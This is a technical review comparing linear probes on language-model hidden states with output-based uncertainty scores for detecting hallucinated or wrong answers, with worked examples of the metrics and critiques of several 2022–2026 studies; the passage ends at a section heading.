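# Hallucination and correctness probes compared with uncertainty scores

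## The probes, the uncertainty scores and how they are compared

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and some of what it writes is false. Researchers have developed two kinds of detector that try to flag false answers without looking anything up. One kind uses the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, or how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. The other uses the model's hidden states, also called activations, which are the vectors it computes for each token at each layer of the network before producing its output. A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict a label. In hallucination detection, the label is usually whether the answer is wrong.

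Probes are harder to use than output scores because they require access to the model's internals, which most commercial services do not provide, and a set of answers already labeled right or wrong. Many output scores need no labeled answers. A probe is therefore worth the extra work only if the activations carry information about correctness that the output lacks, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether they do.

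### Hallucinations, wrong answers and labels

"Hallucination" usually means text that sounds plausible but is false. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. A factuality hallucination contradicts the real world or invents something nobody can verify. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, a supplied document or the model's own earlier reasoning. Even a summary in which every sentence is true can count as a faithfulness hallucination if it includes facts that are missing from the document.

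A wrong answer is simply one that doesn't match the correct answer. A model that copies the correct two figures from a company's accounts but divides when it should subtract gives a wrong answer, though few people would say it made anything up. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a narrower class, confabulations, as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that a different random seed gives a different answer. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, a model may answer KRAS G12C on one try, which is right, and KRAS G12D on the next. The paper separates confabulations from errors that a model repeats every time because its training data contained a common misconception. This distinction matters for detection because asking the question again exposes arbitrary errors but not consistent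 ones.

Most experiments nevertheless mark each answer as right or wrong, and treat a detector of wrong answers as a hallucination detector. Farquhar and colleagues also score their method against all incorrect answers, including errors the model makes consistently.

Papers mark answers as right or wrong in different ways. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) compares the model's answers to trivia questions with a reference string. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) scores short answers by word overlap with the reference and uses GPT-4 to judge sentence-length ones. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) uses questions about financial filings with numerical answers, and accepts an answer within 2% of the reference after allowing for differences such as percent versus decimal. When a second model re-graded 120 of those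 answers, it agreed with 90% of the "right" marks and 93% of the "wrong" ones. Wang estimates the remaining label error at 4–6%.

Long texts are harder to label because true and false claims appear in the same paragraph. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date and citation in a model's answer and label it as supported or not. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In passages where the researchers had planted errors, the procedure caught 729 of the 904 errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. A detector's accuracy is always measured against labels of this kind, so its correct judgements count as mistakes when the grader mislabelled the answer.

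### The linear probe

The usual probe is logistic regression. It takes a hidden state h and computes

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where w is a list of weights as long as h (4,096 numbers in many models with seven billion parameters), b is a single number, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. The product w·h measures how far the hidden state lies along one particular direction. If w·h + b comes to 0, the probe gives 0.5; if it comes to 2, the probe gives 0.88. Training adjusts w and b on marked answers and leaves the language model itself unchanged.

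Before fitting a probe, a researcher has to choose the layer and token whose hidden state it will use. A model with 32 layers and a 200-token answer has 6,400 hidden states to choose from. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tried five layers of OPT-6.7b, an early open model from Facebook, and got the best average accuracy, 71%, at layer 20 of 32. The last layer gave 64%. They guessed that the last layer is mostly about choosing the next token, while the layers near the input handle low-level features of the text. Later work has not settled on a depth. Wang uses the layer two-thirds of the way up, and Obeso and colleagues use one 95% of the way up. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), middle-layer probes held up more consistently than last-layer ones when the questions changed. Wang fixed the layer in advance because trying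 every layer and reporting the best one on the test data would overstate the probe's performance.

The token position a probe reads limits what it can detect. Kossen and colleagues compare probes at the last token of the prompt and at the end of the answer. At the last token of the prompt no answer exists yet, so a pre-generation probe can only estimate how likely the model is to get the question right, and it would give two different answers to the same question the same score. At the end of the answer, the hidden state depends on the question and on every word the model has written, so the probe can in principle tell a good answer from a bad one. The practical advantage of the earlier position is that a system could decline a question or hand it to a person before generating a word.

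A third option, called pooling, is to combine information from many tokens. Wang averages the hidden states over all the tokens of the answer and applies the probe to the average. Obeso and colleagues apply the probe to each token and take the highest value within a name or date, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. An average over a 400-token answer gives the hidden state at those digits a weight of 1/400, though the hidden states at later tokens may also reflect the mistake.

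Running a trained probe takes almost no extra computation. The model computes its hidden states anyway, and the probe adds one dot product per answer, or one per token if it scores each token separately.

### The output-level scores

**Perplexity.** At each step the model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary and one token gets written. Call the probability of the written token at step t p(y_t), and let G be the number of tokens in the answer. The average negative log-probability and the perplexity are

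$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{t=1}^{G} \log p(y_t), \qquad \mathrm{perplexity} = e^{\mathrm{NLL}}$$

Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.105, 0.693 and 0.223, which average 0.341, so the perplexity is e to the power 0.341, or about 1.41. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 1. Averaging corrects for length, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities (here 0.36) and shrinks as the answer gets longer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this correction has some empirical success but little theory behind it.

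**Token entropy.** Perplexity uses only the tokens that got written. Entropy uses the full distribution at each step:

$$H(p_t) = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

where v runs over the vocabulary. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) lists several ways to boil the steps down to one number, among them the mean entropy, the peak entropy and the lowest top-token probability anywhere in the answer. In the three-token example that last figure is 0.5. All of these come free with the answer, provided the model's probabilities are available.

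Uncertainty scores computed from token probabilities share a weakness, which is that they measure uncertainty about wording rather than facts. If a model asked for the capital of France splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", its entropy is high even though both answers mean the same thing. Azaria and Mitchell add that the probability of a sentence depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are, so it is a weak guide to truth.

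**Semantic entropy.** Kuhn and colleagues designed this score to remove the doubt about wording. It takes three steps: sample several answers to the same question, sort them into groups that share a meaning, and compute the entropy over the groups. Two answers go into the same group if each one implies the other in the context of the question, and a smaller language model usually makes that judgement. With c standing for a meaning group and P(c) for its total probability,

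$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\log P(c)$$

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate semantic entropy with three answers that have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy is 0.94 nats (using natural logarithms). If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the first two have the same meaning, so they are grouped together with a combined probability of 0.9, and the entropy drops to 0.33 nats.

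A discrete version of semantic entropy ignores the token probabilities and uses each group's share of the samples, so it also works on models that return only text. If ten samples fall into groups of six, three and one, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230, or about 0.90 nats. If all ten samples give the same answer, the semantic entropy is 0, the most confident score possible, even if that answer is wrong.

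Five to ten samples per question multiply the cost of answering by about the same factor, as Kossen and colleagues note. Sorting ten answers may take up to 45 pairwise comparisons, although Kuhn and colleagues found this cheap next to the sampling. (Kossen and colleagues' own proposal, the semantic entropy probe, is a probe trained to predict this score from a single hidden state.)

**Sampling agreement.** A simpler use of the same samples is to count how many match the answer the user receives:

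$$c = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{match}(a_i, a_0)$$

with a_0 the answer given, a_1 to a_k the resamples, and match equal to 1 or 0. Wang uses k = 8. In the ten-sample example, agreement is 0.6 if the user's answer belongs to the largest group and 0.1 if it belongs to the smallest, while semantic entropy is 0.90 in both cases. Kang and colleagues describe this as the difference between scoring a question and scoring a question together with an answer.

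**P(True).** Here the model receives its own answer back in a new prompt, with the question whether it is true or false. The score is the probability of "True" as a fraction of the probability of "True" and "False" together:

$$P(\mathrm{True}) = \frac{p(\text{"True"})}{p(\text{"True"}) + p(\text{"False"})}$$

This method needs one more forward pass (one run of the network over the question and answer), and the model doesn't have to generate long text. Kadavath and colleagues got better results on short answers by also showing the model five of its own samples, and better calibration by adding labeled examples to the prompt, though both changes require more compute.

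**Verbalized confidence.** One can also ask the model how confident it is and use the reply as the score, so "80%" becomes 0.8. This takes a few extra tokens and doesn't require access to probabilities. Only this score and the text-based sampling methods work on any chatbot. The score is coarse, though. On a scale in steps of ten points, only eleven values are possible, so a thousand answers will include many ties.

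| Detector | Extra computation per answer | Marked answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, token entropy | None | None |
| Semantic entropy | About 5–10 further answers, plus comparisons of meaning | None |
| Sampling agreement | About 8–10 further answers | None |
| P(True) | One forward pass, more if the prompt includes samples | None, or a few in the prompt |
| Verbalized confidence | A short reply | None |
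| Linear probe | One vector product | Usually hundreds or thousands |

### Ranking and calibration

The standard measure is the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, where a higher score means the answer is more likely to be wrong and a tie counts as half. Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

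A trained detector can score above chance even when the model has learned nothing, so chance is not always the right baseline. Wang fitted the usual probe to a copy of a model with random weights, and it still scored 0.625, because even random activations reflect surface features of the text.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the example is divided by ten, the detector still ranks five of the six pairs correctly, but it now gives even the highest-scored answer only a 9% chance of being wrong, in a set where two answers in five are wrong. This change destroys calibration. Among answers that a calibrated detector marks as 30% likely to be wrong, about 30% are wrong. One measure of calibration, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the predicted and observed rates after predictions are sorted into bins. The Brier score reflects both calibration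 and ranking. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for wrong, 0 for right), so lower is better. In the example, dividing the scores by ten raises it from 0.17 to 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

Ranking answers by uncertainty is enough for sending the most doubtful fifth to a human reviewer, but telling a user that an answer has a 30% chance of being wrong requires a calibrated score.

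### Origins

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced two of the main approaches in the same paper, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. These were P(True) and a trained predictor called P(IK), for "I know", which estimates from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. To make training labels for P(IK), they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 of the 30 were right, the question entered the training set 20 times as "I know" and 10 times as "I don't know". They then added an extra output (a "head") to the network and trained it together with the whole model. P(IK) therefore differs from a probe in the current sense, because training a probe leaves the model's weights unchanged.

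On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 with a Brier score of 0.151. On arithmetic, which it was not trained on, it reached 0.928 with a Brier score of 0.194. It therefore ranked the arithmetic questions better than the trivia questions, but its probabilities were further off. Kadavath and colleagues also raised the concern, which persists in the field, that such a predictor might learn how hard a question is in general and nothing specific to the model. They compared two models of similar ability with different training data, and each predicted its own performance somewhat better than the other's, which suggests that the predictors learned more than general difficulty.

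A year later Azaria and Mitchell published SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), which left the language model frozen. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers. They fed the model 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few examples in the prompt, gave about 54%, and comparing the probability of a sentence after "It is true that" and after "It is false that" gave 56%. These large margins did much to suggest that models hold information about truth that their output does not show. But most of the sentences were made from tables and templates rather than written by the model.

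Kuhn and colleagues at Oxford introduced semantic entropy in the same year, and Farquhar and colleagues published a fuller study in *Nature* in 2024. The *Nature* study was also an early comparison of the two families. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over the sampled answers, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a logistic regression probe on the model's final hidden state. In that study, the probe did no better than ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning. This result was much less favourable to probes than SAPLMA had suggested.

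### Why the comparison needs an output baseline

A probe with an AUROC of 0.75 has found a signal in the hidden states, but the same signal may be available in the model's output. The model computes its token probabilities by multiplying the last layer's hidden state by a fixed matrix and rescaling the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. Perplexity and token entropy are therefore functions of hidden states. When the model spreads its probability over many tokens, that spread is already present in the activations, and a probe trained to predict errors will pick it up because spread correlates with error. Such a probe would be a roundabout way to measure uncertainty that the token probabilities already express.

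*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured how large this overlap can be. A linear probe on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the model's loss on each token, which measures how badly the model predicted the next word of a Wikipedia text. Controlling for the top token's probability and the size of the activation vector lowered the correlation to 0.289, and controlling for entropy as well lowered it to 0.211. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed 60.3% of the raw correlation on average, with a range from 44% to 76%. A raw probe score is therefore a poor measure of what the activations add beyond confidence. The 60.3% figure does not carry over directly to wrong answers, because loss on the next token is tied to the model's confidence almost by construction, while whether a paragraph of reasoning reaches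 the right number is tied to it much more loosely.

Baselines also differ in how much of the model's output they use. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked image-reading models yes-or-no questions about pictures and tried to recover details of each picture from different stages of the computation. They could recover nearly all the details from the hidden states. The logits (output scores) for "yes" and "no" mainly held information about what had affected the answer, such as noise added to the image. Using more of the logits also let the researchers recover properties of the object that the question hadn't mentioned. Perplexity reduces the output distribution to a single number, so a probe that beats perplexity may still use no information beyond what the full distribution contains.

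A probe trained on correctness could improve on any measure of uncertainty, because it targets error directly. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) stresses that uncertainty and error are different: a model can be confidently wrong, or rightly unsure about an ambiguous question. However, the model may not represent its errors as errors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) contrasts correctness with refusal. The model itself decides whether to refuse, so its activations must encode that decision somewhere, but correctness is a relation between the output and the world that the model may never compute. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) report a class of hallucinations whose hidden states largely overlap with those of factual answers. No probe will separate these hallucinations from factual answers well, however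 much training data it gets.

### Trained probes against untrained scores

Even a direct comparison with an output score can mislead, because a probe is fitted on marked answers, usually from the same dataset as the test, while perplexity uses none. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared probes with direct queries, in which the model's own probabilities pick between two answers. With the model GPT-J, the probe won by 71.0% to 50.4% on CREAK, a set of true and false claims, and by less than a point on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Much of the advantage came from better calibration on uncertain cases, and confident disagreements in which the probe was right and the query wrong were rare outside CREAK. They then trained a smaller model, GPT2-XL, on correct question-and-answer pairs, and the probe's lead disappeared on two of three datasets. The trained model's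 direct answers beat the probe on the version without this extra training by 6.9 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and by 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. This overcorrects somewhat, because training a whole model is a heavier intervention than fitting a probe.

Labels can improve a probe more than they can improve a single score like perplexity. One can use them to fit a curve that turns perplexity into a probability of error, which improves calibration, but a rising curve keeps the answers in the same order and so doesn't change the AUROC. A probe with 4,096 weights can use anything in the hidden state that correlates with errors in the training set, including the topic, the type of question and the length of the answer. For example, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) observes that long solutions are wrong more often. A probe that has learned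 to predict errors in long answers about compound interest is useful on that dataset, even if it has not detected the model's own uncertainty.

Relying on labels also has a drawback. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a supervised detector relies on future questions resembling past ones, and that people most need a detector when they don't. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of many detection methods, likewise finds that more supervision often makes a detector more accurate on familiar data but transfer less well to other data. Sampling methods have the advantage of using much more computation, since they generate ten extra answers while a probe computes one vector product. A probe can also perform below its potential because it has too few labels. Farquhar and colleagues drew 400 training questions from each dataset, while *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* used 1,800 and found that doubling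 or quadrupling that number brought only small gains on familiar data.

For someone choosing a detector to install, it may be right to compare a trained probe with untrained uncertainty scores. They already know whether they have labels, and they need to know which method catches more errors for the money. But a test of whether activations hold information that the output lacks should fit the output scores to the labels too. The usual way to do this is with a fitted output baseline, a classifier trained on several output-level scores with the same labels and the same training and test split as the probe. Adding this baseline can change the conclusion. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe clearly beat the text-based baselines but was statistically indistinguishable from a fitted entropy score.

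## Direct comparisons on short and multiple-choice answers

Researchers often test hallucination detectors on short factual questions because a program can grade the answers against a reference. In two such studies from 2024, on models now several generations old, probes did better than uncertainty scores. In 2026, one group found that plain output confidence did better. Another group found that activations did better on multiple-choice questions, but it compared them with a weak output score.

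### Five kinds of score on eight models

*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) compared a trained probe with four kinds of output score on eight open models. The models were Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral (46.7 billion parameters), each in a base version and an "instruct" version trained further to follow instructions.

Their first task was to separate true statements from false ones. The true statements came from T-REx, a collection of facts extracted from Wikipedia, and the researchers made the false ones by swapping in an object of the same type, as in "Victor Hugo was born in China". In the second task, the models answered questions from PopQA, such as "What is George Rankin's occupation?", and the researchers used each score to predict whether the answer would be right, without using the answer itself. The probe was a small neural network applied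 to the 24th layer. They trained it on about 54,000 labeled statements for the first task and 11,000 questions for the second.

The study measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Like the AUROC, it has a maximum of 1, but its chance level equals the share of positive examples. Chance was 0.5 on the statements and between 0.11 and 0.27 on PopQA, depending on how many questions the model got right. On the statements, the probe beat the mean token log-probability by about 0.3 on average. It beat nearly every other score by at least 0.1, and only the stated confidence of Mistral 7B Instruct came close. On PopQA, the probe again did best for all eight models, while the other scores were near or below chance for every model except Falcon 40B Instruct.

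The output scores in this study were weaker than they needed to be. "Victor Hugo was born in France" and "Victor Hugo was born in China" differ only in the last word, so averaging probability over the whole sentence mostly measures how common its words are. The probability of the last word alone would have been a better test of whether the model had learned the fact. On PopQA, the score called sequence probability was the average log-probability of the question's tokens, so it measured how predictable the question was and did not use the answer. Only sampling agreement, computed from ten responses, used text the model generated in reply. Mahaut and colleagues therefore never compared the probe with the perplexity of the model's answers, which is the comparison most people would now want. They also acknowledge that training gave the probe an advantage over the untrained scores.

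Some of what the probe learned carried over to new material. The T-REx probe had an AUPRC of 0.59 to 0.81 on PopQA questions and answers rewritten as statements, which was 0.15 to 0.31 lower than on the original data. It scored 0.73 to 0.91 on T-REx statements translated into French, despite having trained only on English. Most facts got similar scores however they were worded, but for some the scores varied across about eight paraphrases with a standard deviation of up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

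### Probing the words that carry the answer

Earlier probes usually read the last token of the response or the last token of the prompt. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tried reading the exact answer tokens instead, which are the tokens that would change the answer's correctness if altered. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", these are the tokens in "Hartford". The researchers also computed the output scores on the exact answer tokens.

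They tested the base and instruct versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets, without restricting the length of their answers. Most datasets had 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples. The output scores were P(True) and the minimum, maximum or mean of the token probabilities or logits, computed over the whole response or only the exact answer tokens. The probe was a logistic regression, with its layer chosen using validation data.

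The choice of tokens made a large difference to both kinds of detector. For Mistral 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, moving the probe from the last generated token to the last exact answer token raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. The same change raised the AUROC of the minimum-logit score from 0.63 to 0.75. The minimum-logit score at the exact answer therefore beat the probe at the last generated token, and in this case the choice of tokens mattered more than the choice between activations and outputs.

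With both kinds of detector at their best tokens, the probe at the last exact answer token beat the best output score in 37 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset in the paper's full results, tied in one and lost in two. Its lead depended heavily on the task. On three datasets that ask for facts from memory (TriviaQA, HotpotQA without supporting documents, and a set of questions about film roles), the difference ranged from −0.01 to 0.10. The probe had no lead on TriviaQA with the two base models, scoring 0.84 for Mistral and 0.82 for Llama, against 0.85 and 0.82 for the lowest token probability in the exact answer.

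The probe's biggest leads came on tasks where the model picks from a few options. On WinoBias, the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences like "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". For Mistral 7B Instruct, the probe scored 0.92, compared with 0.59 for the best output score. But a probe at the end of the question, before the model had answered, already scored 0.82. Models tend to get these sentences wrong when the right answer goes against a gender stereotype, so a probe could predict many errors just by recognising such sentences. Some of the probe's advantage over the output scores may therefore come from information that anyone could get by reading the question.

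One of the two comparisons the probe lost looks like an artifact of the data. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the mean logit over the base Mistral model's answer tokens scored 0.93 and the probe scored 0.84. But the mean probability over the same tokens scored 0.02, far below chance, and the minimum logit scored 0.49. Such erratic results may come from how the model worded its labels or from a mistake in the table.

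For open-ended questions, Orgad and colleagues located the exact answer tokens by string matching if the response contained the reference answer, and otherwise asked Mistral 7B Instruct to extract them. Right and wrong answers therefore often went through different procedures, and any systematic difference in where the extracted words ended could have helped the probe tell them apart. Orgad and colleagues reduced one source of bias by dropping questions where extraction failed. They also showed that a model could extract the answer from its own responses at least 95% of the time, so the method doesn't depend on having the reference answer.

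#### Transfer, types of error and choosing between answers

Orgad and colleagues then trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, which earlier researchers had taken as evidence that models represent truth in a universal way. But the transferred probes rarely had a higher AUROC than the minimum logit over the exact answer tokens, a score that needs no training.

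The test favored the probes in two ways. The study used the layer and token that worked best on the target dataset, and it took the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so a probe that ranked answers backwards counted as a success. Probes did transfer between tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness.

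They also sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and used a separate probe to detect each pattern from the activations of a single answer. The probes detected questions where the model would give many different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but reached only 0.59 to 0.67 on questions where it would keep repeating the same wrong answer. Checking whether sampled answers agree also detects the first kind of question, without a probe.

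In a final experiment, the researchers used the correctness probe to choose among the 30 answers to each question. For Mistral 7B Instruct, this improved accuracy on all three datasets tested, with gains of 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the model showed no clear preference for the right answer. This result is harder to explain by question difficulty, because a probe that only detected hard questions would have given all 30 answers much the same score.

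### A study in which output confidence won

The clearest result against probes comes from *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models, from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 TriviaQA questions. The output score, called confidence, was the product of the answer's token probabilities, adjusted for length. The probe was a logistic regression on hidden states from positions 0 to 4, where position 0 is the last token of the prompt and position 4 comes after four generated tokens.

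Confidence outperformed the probe in all five models with 410 million parameters or more. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.752 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.671 for the probe, and 0.761 on Pythia-6.9B, compared with 0.660. The probe did slightly better in the two smallest models, but they answered only 13% and 10% of the questions correctly, so the probe had very few correct answers to learn from.

These figures come from the paper's table of results, which differs from its abstract and introduction. For Pythia-6.9B, the abstract gives a gap of 0.157, but the AUROCs in the table differ by 0.101. The abstract may be using the score of the probe at position 0, which was 0.603, since the gap between that probe and confidence is close to 0.157. For Qwen2.5-7B, the introduction gives a gap of 0.087 and the table gives 0.081.

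With 500 questions, the smaller gaps are uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B gave about 180 wrong answers and 320 right ones, and an AUROC near 0.67 on that many answers has a standard error of about 0.026. The leads of 0.023 to 0.043 in the three mid-sized models could easily be noise, but those in the two largest models are probably real.

Roy and colleagues report the probe's best result over all positions and layers, which favours the probe. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this is the best of 140 candidates, so the figure is probably too high. Confidence still performed better, although its result was not selected this way.

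The small training set put the probe at a disadvantage. Five-fold cross-validation on 500 questions leaves 400 for training, while Orgad and colleagues used thousands from the same dataset, TriviaQA. The TriviaQA AUROCs below show how much difference this may have made. The first four rows are from Orgad and colleagues and the last two from Roy and colleagues.

| Model | Probe at last prompt token | Probe within the answer | Average probability, whole answer | Best output score |
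|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.60 | 0.66 (best of positions 0–4) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.67 (best of positions 0–4) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The output scores in the last two rows are in line with the others, but the probes are far worse. Even at the last prompt token, where both groups read the same position, Roy and colleagues' probes scored at least 0.10 lower. The shortage of training data is the most likely explanation, since the models are similar in size and the questions come from the same dataset, although the models and marking rules also differ. The type of classifier seems to matter little. Using a small neural network added about 0.01 to the AUROC, and varying how far the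 hidden states were compressed before fitting changed it by at most 0.02. Roy and colleagues also repeated the analysis with 100 and 250 questions, but they report only that the pattern across positions stayed the same, so it is unclear whether the probes were still improving at 500.

The token positions used may also have hurt the probe. Confidence covers the whole answer, while the probe's last position comes after only four tokens. In Orgad and colleagues' experiments, the signal was strong right after the prompt, faded as the model began to write and peaked at the exact answer. A probe that stops at position 4 will miss that peak whenever the answer comes later. This probably affected a minority of questions, because Roy and colleagues accepted only answers that matched the reference exactly. The correct answers must therefore have been short, though a long name can still take more than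 four tokens.

Roy and colleagues' study therefore shows that a few hundred marked answers may not be enough for a probe to beat an output score that needs no training. It is weaker evidence that the activations contain less information than the output. The "correction" in the title refers to a separate experiment where adding the probe's direction to the model's activations failed to turn any wrong answer into a right one. A signal can help detect errors without causing them, so this failure isn't evidence against probes as detectors.

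### Warnings before the first word

Roy and colleagues argue that the main advantage of probes is timing. A probe can read the last prompt token and flag a question before the model has written anything, which they say output scores "structurally cannot provide". This is true of the confidence score they used, which needs a finished answer, but not of output scores in general. The entropy of the model's distribution over its first token, which they did not test, is available at the same time as the position-0 hidden state, so a system could use it to stop the model before it writes anything.

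How well first-token entropy would work depends on the format of the answer. If the model replies with just a name, the first token usually determines which name it gives, so high entropy suggests uncertainty about the answer. But if the reply starts with "The capital of Connecticut is", the first token's entropy is low whether or not the model is uncertain about the capital. A probe doesn't have this problem because it can detect uncertainty that has not yet affected the next token.

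Mahaut and colleagues tested three other output scores that don't require the model to answer the question: the probability of the question itself, the model's stated confidence that it knows the answer, and the probability of "Yes" when asked whether it does. On PopQA, these scores were mostly near chance, and the probe beat all three. Probes may well be better at predicting errors before the model answers, but this needs to be tested in experiments that include first-token entropy as a baseline.

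The evidence that position 0 is an especially good place to probe is also weak. Probes scored significantly higher there than at position 4 in two of the seven models, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B, and only the difference in Pythia-1.4B stays significant after correcting for seven tests. In that model, the probe scored 0.663 at position 0 and 0.580 at position 4, but the best result over all positions was 0.726. Either a position in between was better than both, or the two sets of results used different layers.

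### Scoring the options in multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions allow a different test, because the benchmark supplies the wrong answers as well as the right one. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked for a direction in the hidden states that leads from wrong answers to right ones. They fed the model a question with each candidate answer in turn and took the hidden state at the last token, scaled to length 1. For each question they subtracted the average state of the wrong answers from the state of the right answer, then averaged these differences over 50 questions:

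$$d = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\left[\,h(Q_i, A_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i} h(Q_i, w_{ik})\right], \qquad \mathrm{score}(Q, A) = \frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}\cdot h(Q, A)$$

Here A⁺ is the right answer, the w's are the K wrong answers, and h is the scaled hidden state. The model's choice is the candidate with the highest score. A logistic regression probe trained on the same examples came within 2.1 percentage points of this method's accuracy, so the results also apply to ordinary linear probes.

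Subtracting the wrong answers was essential. With Gemma-2-2B, the resulting direction picked the right option 66.5% of the time. When the researchers instead subtracted the hidden state for a blank answer, the direction mainly recorded whether any answer was present. It picked the right option only 27.6% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, scoring answers with the activation direction was more accurate than log-probability scoring in all five models tested, by up to 32 points. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, the gains ranged from 38 to 52 points. The direction also detected wrong answers better on ARC-Challenge with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, with an AUROC of 0.693 compared with 0.578 for log-probability.

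That AUROC measures how well the method judges answers supplied by the benchmark, not how well it detects the model's own mistakes. The test set had 1,999 question-answer pairs, and the benchmark deliberately made about three-quarters of the answers wrong. The researchers also tested the direction on model-generated answers, using it to choose among five attempts at each TriviaQA question. This gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answers and 46.7% for perfect choices. They attribute the result to the change of format, since the direction came from short, tidy answers and the generated ones varied in length.

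The log-probability score had its own weakness because it used what is often called cloze scoring. The model sees the question and one candidate answer at a time, and the score is the average log-probability of the candidate's words, so a correct answer in unusual words can lose to a wrong one in familiar words. The more common method is to list the options with letters and compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". The wording of the options then matters much less, and the model can compare them.

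Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a model's hidden states contain more information about correctness than its output reflects. Their evidence isn't conclusive, because they compared the direction only with cloze scoring, and a score from lettered questions might have matched or beaten it. But hidden states may still add information when the output scores are stronger. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding hidden states to a combination of output scores raised the AUROC on multiple-choice answers by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model.

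#### Different directions for different tasks

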